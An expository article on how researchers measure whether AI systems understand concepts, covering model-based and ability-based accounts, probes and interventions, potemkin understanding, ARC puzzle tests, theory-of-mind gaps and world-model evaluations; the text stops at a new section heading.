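# Measuring whether a learning system understands a concept

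## What it means to measure understanding of a concept

Measuring machine understanding means finding out, by tests or by inspection, whether an artificial system grasps a concept or only gives right answers about it. Artificial intelligence researchers, cognitive scientists and philosophers all work on the problem. It matters in practice because people who believe a system understands medicine or law will rely on it in untested cases. Nobody can observe understanding directly, in machines or in people, so researchers measure proxies. These are signals they take to accompany understanding, such as consistent use of a concept or an orderly internal arrangement of its instances. The concept or domain in question is called the target.

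### Two systems that predict a fall

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observations and returns the entry for the given time. EQUATION computes d = 0.5gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On one assessment, with figures invented for the example, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula leaves out air resistance, which affects real measurements.

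Two fictional scientists then disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark, who thinks performance is at least part of understanding, picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because the formula captures something about how the distances come about, and he treats the score only as indirect evidence of that. They accept the same facts but disagree about whether performance is at least part of understanding or only evidence of it, roughly as a fever is evidence of an infection.

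Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding is a matter of a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. On an ability-based account, it is a matter of what the system can do. Someone can hold an ability-based account and still disagree with Dr Benchmark. Suppose the table has entries for whole seconds only. For 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres. Chen and colleagues point out that a test on new inputs is enough to favour EQUATION on an ability-based account. A table with a rule for interpolating between entries would pass that test, but it would still fail if the question were about a fall on the Moon. EQUATION would need only a new value of g (about 1.6, which gives 5 metres), while LOOK-UP would need a fresh set of measurements.

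Both accounts have problems. An ability extends beyond the performance anyone has observed, so the assessor has to decide how far. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? Scores also lose their value as evidence once developers optimise a system for them. The model-based account needs a criterion for which internal properties matter, and the techniques for detecting them are often indirect and sometimes unreliable. Having the right internal structure may also not be enough. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it, and most people would hesitate to say that she understands the law.

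Chen and colleagues do not choose between the two accounts. They allow for hybrids, and for further requirements that a system have the right history or conscious experience, the kind of requirement associated with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. A benchmark score can settle an ability-based claim if the test is broad enough, but even a very high score is only indirect evidence for a model-based claim.

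### What there is to inspect inside a network

Anyone can read LOOK-UP's table or EQUATION's formula, but most of the systems people argue about are neural networks, which are much harder to read. A neural network is a function that turns inputs into outputs through a series of layers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes one layer as σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies the incoming numbers x by weights W, adds constants b, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function σ. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts these parameters on example data until the outputs are close to the desired ones, and developers then test the network on data not used in training. A network that sorts pictures into cats and everything else might take in a 28-by-28-pixel image as a list of 784 numbers and return a probability for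 each label. A large language model is a network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

Training can produce something like LOOK-UP or something like EQUATION, and we cannot tell which from the network's design. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks with millions of parameters on randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the labels perfectly, which they could only do by memorising, since there was no rule to find. When the labels were real, networks of the same kind did well on new examples. Freeborn reads the long argument over memorisation and generalisation as a "proxy battle" about understanding. That seems right, although good results on test data do not show what a network has learned that lets it generalise.

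To measure understanding of a concept, researchers look at a network's activations, the numbers that the units in a layer output for a given input. The pattern of activations for an input is the network's representation of it. A feature is a direction or other component of a representation that corresponds to a property of the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also do this, so Templeton and colleagues checked that the feature activated most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present.

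Researchers mostly use two tools to find concepts in a model's representations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features out of many. They then look at what activates each feature and try to name it. To build a probe, researchers first choose a property, such as the tense of a sentence, and then train a small classifier to predict it from the model's representations.

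Neither tool shows that the network uses what the researcher has found. Researchers test this with interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal state made to see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model had earlier answered that it had none, but now it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature is a cause of the output and not just correlated with it. This is good evidence of a causal connection, although ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation and may exaggerate what the feature does in an ordinary conversation. Another kind of intervention, ablation, removes or neutralises a component or feature.

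### Evaluating a claim in five steps

Claims about machine understanding have the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is the target. Chen and colleagues give a procedure for checking such claims.

1. Specify the system. It may be a general technique or architecture, one trained model with its parameters fixed, a trained model with access to tools or human prompting, or a model and its helpers taken together as a unit.
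2. Specify the target, since a system can understand one aspect of a domain and not another.
3. Say which notion of understanding is in play: model-based, ability-based or a hybrid, with any added requirement about history or experience.
4. Compare the evidence with that notion and with the scope of the claim. Decide whether the evidence would constitute understanding or only support an inference to it, and narrow S or T if the claim outruns it.
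5. State whether S understands T.

A narrow first example is the claim that a certain network trained on games of Othello understands the state of the board. Chen and colleagues mention such a network, which learned from legal sequences of play. The system is one trained model, and the target is the position on the board at a given point in the game, not strategy or other board games. The notion of understanding is model-based, and the evidence is of the right kind for it, because probes could read the state of the game off the network's internal activity. Step four still requires care, because a successful probe shows that the information is there but not whether the network relies on it when choosing a move. Probes alone support the claim that the network represents the board, which counts in favour of a model-based understanding of it. An intervention that altered the represented position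 and changed the moves to match would support the stronger claim that the network understands the board.

Some claim that large language models understand the law because GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored within the top 10% on the bar exam. The first problem arises at step one, because the evidence concerns one trained model and the claim covers a whole class. "The law" could also mean legal doctrine, drafting contracts or advising clients, and the exam samples only some of this. It is also unclear which notion of understanding is meant. If it is ability-based, the score needs to predict performance outside the exam. It does so reasonably well for law graduates, because those with high marks also tend to have knowledge, experience and general ability. Chen and colleagues note that a model's score reflects no real-world legal experience and may not reflect the capacity to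 generalise that the exam picks up in people. After step four, the evidence supports little more than the claim that GPT-4 answers bar exam questions better than most human candidates, and a perfect score from a newer model would not resolve these problems.

### Why researchers look for connections

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains why people deciding whom or what to rely on ask about understanding and not just track record. A track record takes work to assemble and mostly covers routine conditions, and two agents with the same record can differ internally in ways that show up only in a new case. The paper contrasts a novice driver with a mechanic. The driver knows the rule to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. The mechanic also knows that the radiator cools the fluid that keeps the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat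 can stop that fluid from circulating. Both will stop the car, but only the mechanic can say which repair would help.

Many philosophers hold that understanding, such as the mechanic's, is a grasp of how things connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces. A person can know that it is raining without knowing why, or when it will stop. What we understand is more like a relation, and on several accounts it is a relation of dependence, such as an effect's dependence on its cause. Grasping a dependence means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Researchers therefore change one element of a question, or one feature inside a network, and check whether the answer changes as it should.

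The dependencies that philosophers describe hold in the target, the thing being understood, as between a thermostat and the temperature. An intervention on a network reveals dependencies inside the network, between a feature and an output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, such as the streets of Manhattan from a map of them. A network's representations are at best a vehicle. Finding that the network's answers depend on some feature is informative to the extent that this dependence mirrors one in the target, which requires a separate check.

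Complex concepts are also connected to simpler ones. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) defines compositionality as building complex ideas from simpler components, and a system that understands the components and their relations should be able to handle new combinations. Some concepts also depend on others as prerequisites. In *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026), a mind starts with a few axioms and gains further concepts by rules, and each rule adds a new concept once the mind has its prerequisites. If a network were organised this way, deleting a prerequisite should damage whatever the network could reach only through it. This prediction is an extrapolation, because the theory describes learning, during which knowledge never shrinks. The theory also allows two minds with the same axioms and concepts to acquire those concepts in different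 orders, so the damage after a deletion would reflect the route that one network took, and another network might lose something else.

Organisation is the hardest of these ideas to pin down. One version is the gathering of many appearances under a single representation, as with the bridge feature, and it leads researchers to ask whether instances of a concept lie together in a network's representations. Another version is economy. Queloz and Beckmann use a standard criterion from information theory. If L stands for length of description, a model M compresses data D when

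L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D),

that is, when the model plus whatever it fails to predict takes less space than the raw data. LOOK-UP is little more than the raw data and saves almost nothing. EQUATION replaces a long table with a short formula and some corrections for air resistance. But compression can come without understanding. A stenographer who copied out the astronomer Tycho Brahe's planetary records in shorthand would shorten them and learn nothing about the planets, whereas Kepler shortened them by finding the laws. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is a by-product of understanding and not the same thing, and so a compact representation is at most a reason to look further.

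### Earlier attempts at a test

Researchers have tried for decades to turn such ideas into tests, but single tests have not held up well. *Understanding Is a Process* (Blaha, Abrams et al., 2022) describes a paper by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that gave at least three full definitions of understanding and seven varieties of it, because programs that satisfied one definition failed another.

In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson responded to this sort of difficulty by proposing four tests to run together: prediction, goal achievement, explanation and re-creation. Their example is an electronic circuit that adds binary digits.

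- For prediction, the system might learn that the output of an AND gate was 1 and have to infer that both inputs were 1.
- For goal achievement, it might have to switch one output on before a deadline while keeping another point in the circuit off.
- Explanation requires picking out the cause that matters. If one input of an AND gate was on all along and the other has just come on, the second explains the change.
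- For re-creation, the system could build an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates.

Bieger and Thórisson concede that a system without understanding could pass some of these tests, but think it unlikely to pass them all. This is plausible, but they only argue for it and don't report trying the tests on an actual system.

*An Experiment in Measuring Understanding* (Steels, Verheyen and van Trijp, 2022) treats understanding as a process of raising and answering questions. It lists seven possible measures, including how many questions remain open, how many fragments remain unconnected and how much ambiguity remains, but the experiment counted only questions and answers. The program worked through a recipe for almond cookies, raised 337 questions and found answers to 284. The remaining questions were about what to do with the used bowls, so an open question need not mean a failure to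 understand the recipe. The method works because the program keeps its questions as explicit variables in structures that people designed by hand, whereas a neural network has no such list of questions to count.

*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) proposes five tests for a statement that a machine holds. The machine should be able to check the statement, connect it to what it already holds, derive consequences from it, act on it, and delimit it by reporting how far its knowledge extends and refusing what lies beyond. The last test, which has no counterpart among Bieger and Thórisson's four, measures the system's grasp of its own limits. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* also counts assessing one's own knowledge among the abilities that govern reasoning.

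The proxies in the table below turn these ideas into measures that researchers can apply to neural networks. How well each proxy measures understanding, the property it is meant to capture, is called its construct validity. A poor result on any of them can at least be evidence that a system doesn't understand a concept.

| Proxy | Question it answers | Observation that would count against understanding |
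|---|---|---|
| Consistent use of the concept | Does the system apply the concept in the same way across tasks and wordings? | It defines the concept correctly and then misjudges plain instances of it |
| Internal dependencies | Do its answers depend on the properties that matter in the target? | Changing a relevant feature leaves the answer alone, or changing an irrelevant one alters it |
| Composition from simpler parts | Can it handle new combinations of parts that it learned in other combinations? | It gets each part right and the new combination wrong |
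| Arrangement of clusters | Do its representations group inputs as the concept does? | Inputs group by wording or length, and instances of the concept lie scattered |
| Effects of a deletion | Which abilities rest on the concept? | Abilities that should need the concept survive its removal, and no other component has taken over the work |
| Knowledge of its own knowledge | Can it tell what it knows from what it does not? | It is as confident when wrong as when right |

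## Testing whether the system uses the concept consistently

Assessors have good reason to test behaviour first. Suppose a researcher finds a feature inside a network that becomes active for haikus, but the network can't tell a haiku from a limerick. The network then has no understanding of haikus for the feature to explain. Internal measurements become useful once someone has shown that the network can do something, because they can help explain how it does it. Behavioural tests also don't require access to a network's parameters, so anyone who can send questions to a commercial model can run them.

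One correct answer is weak evidence of understanding, so researchers test whether a system's answers are consistent. Someone who understands a concept should be able to define it, recognise instances of it, produce new ones and repair faulty ones, and these answers should agree. Consistency in a wider sense includes handling new combinations of learned parts and being confident only when right, which both need separate tests.

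### Keystones and potemkins

An exam can test a person's understanding of a subject with a few dozen questions, even though an examiner could ask thousands. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will expose the error.

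To make this exact, let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that

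if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

No person who misunderstands the concept would get the whole keystone set right. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets a keystone set right but its interpretation differs from f*. Each string it gets wrong is called a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

In the invented example below, people can interpret "haiku" in only two ways.

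| String | Correct interpretation | Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The definition alone is a keystone set, because only people with the correct interpretation accept it. The model accepts the definition too, but it also accepts the 5-8-5 poem, which is therefore a potemkin. The model may be accepting anything with three lines.

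It follows that exams made for people are valid tests of models if models and people misunderstand in the same ways (F_l = F_h). Strictly, it is enough that every misunderstanding a model can have is one a person can also have. A model that can misunderstand in other ways may pass the exam and then fail on questions that any person with the same marks would find easy.

Nobody can list F_h, so nobody can prove that a given set of questions is a keystone set. Mancoridis and colleagues use definitions as keystones, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. Students who memorise definitions for an exam are a counterexample. If many students do this, a definition is not a keystone and a model's later mistakes are not potemkins in the strict sense, although they are still failures to use the concept.

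### From defining a concept to using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the slant rhyme), 9 concepts from game theory (such as the Nash equilibrium) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers graded the definitions. The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks.

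- In classification, the model judged whether an example was a true instance of the concept. For literary techniques and game theory there were five true and five false examples of each concept. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority verdict of three psychologists as the right answer.
- In constrained generation, the model wrote a new instance under extra conditions. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
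- In editing, the model changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of questions about these correctly defined concepts that the models then answered wrongly. A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" is wrong half the time, so for classification the researchers doubled this share to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. The published classification rate of 0.55 means that the models answered 27.5% of these questions wrongly.

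| Task | Published potemkin rate | Range across models | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

Only the classification rate needs to be halved to get back to a plain error rate, which gives about 28%. The researchers doubled only the classification values, as they state in the notes to their tables. The other two rates, both about 40%, needed no adjustment because a model can't write a valid sonnet half the time by guessing. The models therefore made fewer mistakes on classification than on the other two tasks, even though its published rate is the highest of the three.

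These averages combine very different results. When generating game theory examples, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed on every concept they had defined correctly, while Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when generating examples of biases. Some of the game theory prompts were hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. One required a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and sometimes no repeated numbers. A model could know what Pareto optimality is and still make a mistake on this task. The editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which accounted for 630 of the 791 graded edits.

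The study's largest gap is that no people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they chose these examples to illustrate the point. Many people who can define Pareto optimality would probably also fail to build the payoff table. Without a human error rate, we can't tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to models, and the theory of potemkins depends on that difference. The Reddit posts raise a similar worry. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the bias examples, and whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion.

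The researchers tested the objection that a correct definition alone is too little evidence of understanding. In a simulation, they required a correct definition and several correct classifications, then measured how well the models answered ten further questions about the same concept. Requiring the classifications as well as the definition improved the results only modestly.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these error rates are a poor guide to the systems that people use now.

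### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that misuses a concept may have a wrong but stable idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To separate these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues ask a model to produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then ask it in a separate query whether the result is an instance. The incoherence score is the share of cases where the model's answer doesn't match what it was asked to produce, again doubled so that 1 is the level of guessing. A model can score low and still misunderstand the concept completely. Someone who firmly believed that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would score 0, because they would write 5-8-5 poems and then call them haikus.

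The researchers ran this test on nine models, adding OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, with ten generated examples per concept. They report scores from 0.02 to 0.64, though the lowest overall score in their table is o3-mini's 0.03. The average was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.64, so it contradicted itself on 32% of its examples. On game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance.

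Such scores are also hard to reconcile with the theory of keystones, which treats a model's interpretation as a function with one fixed verdict for each string. A model that produces a pair of words as a slant rhyme and then denies that it is one does not have a single interpretation to compare with f*. The score also doesn't show whether the model went wrong in producing the example or in judging it. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme, so the error was in writing the poem.

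A more general procedure needs no human graders. It starts with questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. When a model answers one correctly, the model writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer, so that a model that approves everything can't score well. The model then grades all the answers in separate queries. The researchers count a potemkin whenever the model rejects an answer it gave as correct or accepts one in which it was told to include an error.

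For example, Claude correctly answered that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound because it misses cases where a model misunderstands something, gives a wrong answer and then approves it. The average was 0.62 after doubling, so the grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases. This figure combines mistakes in answering, planting errors and grading, so it does not show that at least 31% of the models' answers were wrong. The instructions also told the model to accept only answers whose reasoning was completely correct, and a strict grader might reject a right answer because of one careless sentence.

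The two automated measures can rank models very differently. Claude 3.5 was among the most incoherent models, at 0.61, but had the smallest lower bound, 0.36. o3-mini had low incoherence, at 0.03, but a high lower bound, 0.66. An assessor who ran only one of these tests could misjudge either model.

### Rules inferred from a few examples

In September 2026, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) extended a similar test to newer models, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each row of a 3-by-3 grid has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Such rules have no textbook definition for a model to memorise, so the puzzles are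 a useful complement to haikus and Nash equilibria.

By 2026, the best models were close to solving all the puzzles in the original version, ARC-AGI-1. Beger and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that produces the right output grid can use the rule in other ways. They set five tasks for each puzzle:

- write a Python program that carries out the rule (definition);
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule, with all five judgments correct (classification);
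- make up a new pair that follows the rule (constrained generation);
- repair a faulty pair without changing it too much (editing);
- work back from an output grid to an input that would produce it (inversion).

For every puzzle, one program generates fresh valid pairs and another applies the rule, so a computer can grade everything.

The researchers tested five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. On 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the models produced the right output grid 63% to 89% of the time. They passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points depending on the model. The ranking also changed. Gemini and Claude had similar scores on output grids, but Gemini passed all five tasks on about 58% of puzzles and Claude on about 38%. Kimi scored lowest on output grids but did as well as Claude on the full set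 of tasks.

The drop is less impressive than it looks, because a model with an 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 0.85⁵, or about 44%, of the time if the results were independent. Beger and colleagues report such a baseline for each model, and all five models beat it, by 7 to 19 points on these puzzles. They also compared five different tasks with five attempts at the same task, using 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had fully passed before. The different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and the repeated task did so in 20.2%. Without constrained generation, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%, so the evidence that varied tasks find more failures than repetition is weak.

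When the researchers drew ten new versions of the tasks for each of these 20 puzzles, GPT-5.4 failed at least one version on 15 of the puzzles. Passing every task once shows that a model can apply the rule, but not that it will do so reliably.

They also took each program that solved its puzzle's own examples and checked whether the model's classifications and grids agreed with what the program would have produced. They agreed 99.1% of the time when the model's answer was correct, but only 21.1% of the time when it was incorrect. Beger and colleagues take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly formalised. However, a correct program gives correct outputs, so a wrong answer is almost bound to disagree with it. The 21.1% mainly reflects how often the program had a hidden flaw that matched the mistake. The evidence for inconsistency is that models with correct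 programs still made mistakes on the other tasks.

The models did much worse on 50 new handmade puzzles, passing all five tasks on between 1% and 8% of them. Wrong answers made by people were especially hard to reject, and the models accepted between 47% and 71% of these. People's mistakes often come from a nearly correct rule, which makes them harder to spot than a randomly recoloured cell. In some cases that rule may even fit all the examples shown, since a few grids are rarely consistent with only one rule. The researchers ran most models at low reasoning effort, and checked only that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way. As with the earlier study, there is no human score for the full set of tasks.

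### Recognising a belief and predicting from it

Psychologists make a similar distinction in studying theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Explicit theory of mind is recognising what someone believes, and applied theory of mind is using this to predict or judge what they do. In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured the difference as

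gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions.

A gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both or bad at both, so the paper also reports the two accuracies.

One of their four benchmarks, SimpleToM, consists of two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something. For example, Maria might pick up a jar of jam with mould under the lid and take it to the till. The explicit question is whether Maria knows about the mould. The applied questions are whether she will pay for the jam or complain about it, and whether paying would be reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time, but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly only 26.2% of the time. The average of the three scores, 51.5%, would wrongly suggest that the model was mediocre at all three tasks.

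Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 28.9% means the model was systematically wrong. Saxena and colleagues found that some errors came from predicting from the facts rather than from what the character knew about them. That would explain the low score, since Maria would complain if she knew about the mould.

They then tested whether the model lacked an ability or just did not use it. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind before asking about behaviour raised its accuracy from 28.9% to 63.2%, closing roughly half of the gap to its 99.4% on recognition. Briefly training a few added parameters on an answered question from the same family of stories gave 37.1% without the reminder and 69.7% with it, so the reminder accounted for most of the improvement.

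Other abilities recovered less. With the reminder and the extra training, Llama's judgments of behaviour were still right only about a third of the time, and showing it an answered question as an example made them worse, with only 14.0% correct. On DynToM, a benchmark about beliefs that change over time, the best model answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly and Llama only 22.0%, even with tables of the characters' mental states.

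When a model answers correctly only after a reminder, the five-step procedure of Chen and colleagues suggests treating the model with the reminder as a different system from the model alone. With the reminder, Llama can often predict a character's behaviour from the character's belief. Without it, a user who relies on the model will usually get the wrong prediction, even though the model could have told them what the character believed. Saxena and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and the gap was much smaller or even reversed in some of the other comparisons. They tested only three models, of 7 to 20 billion parameters, so their results do not show whether the largest models have the same problem.

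### Whether many answers fit one map

We can also test whether a system's answers about a whole domain, rather than a single concept, could all come from one coherent picture of it. The domain might be the streets of a city. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test this in domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Computer scientists call this combination of states and rules a deterministic finite automaton. In a board game, the states are the positions on the board and the rules determine which moves are legal.

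Researchers have often checked whether the next move a model proposes is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that passing this test can mean little, using a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

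A better test uses longer sequences. Suppose the board has only three rows. On board A, column 1 holds two discs, on board B it holds one, and the other columns are empty. Any single move is legal on both boards. Playing column 1 twice in a row is legal on B but not on A, so this sequence tells them apart. The boundary between two states is the set of such sequences, those that are legal from one state and become illegal from the other only at the last move. If T is the true boundary and M is the boundary implied by the model's own outputs, then

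recall = (sequences in T that the model accepts on B and rejects on A) ÷ (all sequences in T),

precision = (sequences in M that are really legal on B and illegal on A) ÷ (all sequences in M).

The random program accepts everything on every board, so its recall is 0. The distinction test measures recall and precision for pairs of different states. The compression test gives the model two different sequences that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model makes an error if it accepts a continuation after one and rejects it after the other. In practice, a model counts as accepting a sequence if it gives each step a probability above 1%.

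The researchers applied these tests to models they trained on routes through Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
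|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models did very well on ordinary measures. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of points, and a probe could identify the current intersection from each model's representations more than 90% of the time. Yet the shortest-route model usually failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

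To test when this matters, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the model carry on. Without detours, the shortest-route model produced a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with a 50% chance of a detour. It had trained on all sorts of odd routes, whereas a detour leaves the shortest-route model on a kind of route it has rarely seen. So a model can fail half the compression tests, imply an absurd map and still handle detours well. At least in this experiment, distinction scores seem to be a better guide to this robustness than compression scores.

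Large language models showed a similar pattern on puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating completely. But its compression precision was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different clues to follow each set.

### From predicting orbits to finding forces

The taxi study tested finished models on the kind of sequence they had learned from. Another approach is to give a model a new task and see what it carries over. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's laws also gave the forces, and physicists could apply those laws to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also found something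 like Newton's laws.

Their method relies on inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to prefer some patterns over others when limited data would allow many. They train a model further on many small, artificial datasets, in which the answer depends only on the true state of the domain, and look at how it extends each dataset to new inputs. Take a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a model that relies on positions should give them the same answer, whatever the new task is. For sequences that end at different positions, its answers should often differ. If φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, and m(x) is the model's answer after the extra training, the two measures are

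R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)),

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB measures whether the model treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between inputs in different states. Both are necessary because a model that always gave the same answer would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

For the planets, the researchers simulated ten million sequences of positions in different solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters on them. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). The relevant state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A continuous version of the test showed that the model did not rely on this state when generalizing in new tasks. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers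 for orbits in very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's forces were poor even in our own solar system, where it had seen 1% of the true values. To find out which law its predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not contain the distance at all. When they gave the true state to a comparison model, the same search found Newton's law every time.

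Symbolic regression returns a formula even for predictions that follow no law, so the five formulas may not be laws that the model had learned. The comparison with the other model is also a little unfair, because that model received the masses directly. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its positions reveal very little about that mass, since a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. This may explain some of the bad predictions, but it doesn't explain why most of the formulas lack the distance, which the model could work out from the positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, starts by noting that the reason for the failure is still unclear.

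For the board game Othello, there is at least a partial explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict moves, and the networks' top-ranked moves were legal about 90% of the time or more. One of them, a transformer (the design behind most language models), had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not taught the network to treat the board as the basis for new tasks. The researchers then trained networks to output the board itself. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves only requires a network to distinguish between boards that allow different moves, and these networks seem to have learned little more than that.

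## Inspecting what the system's answers depend on

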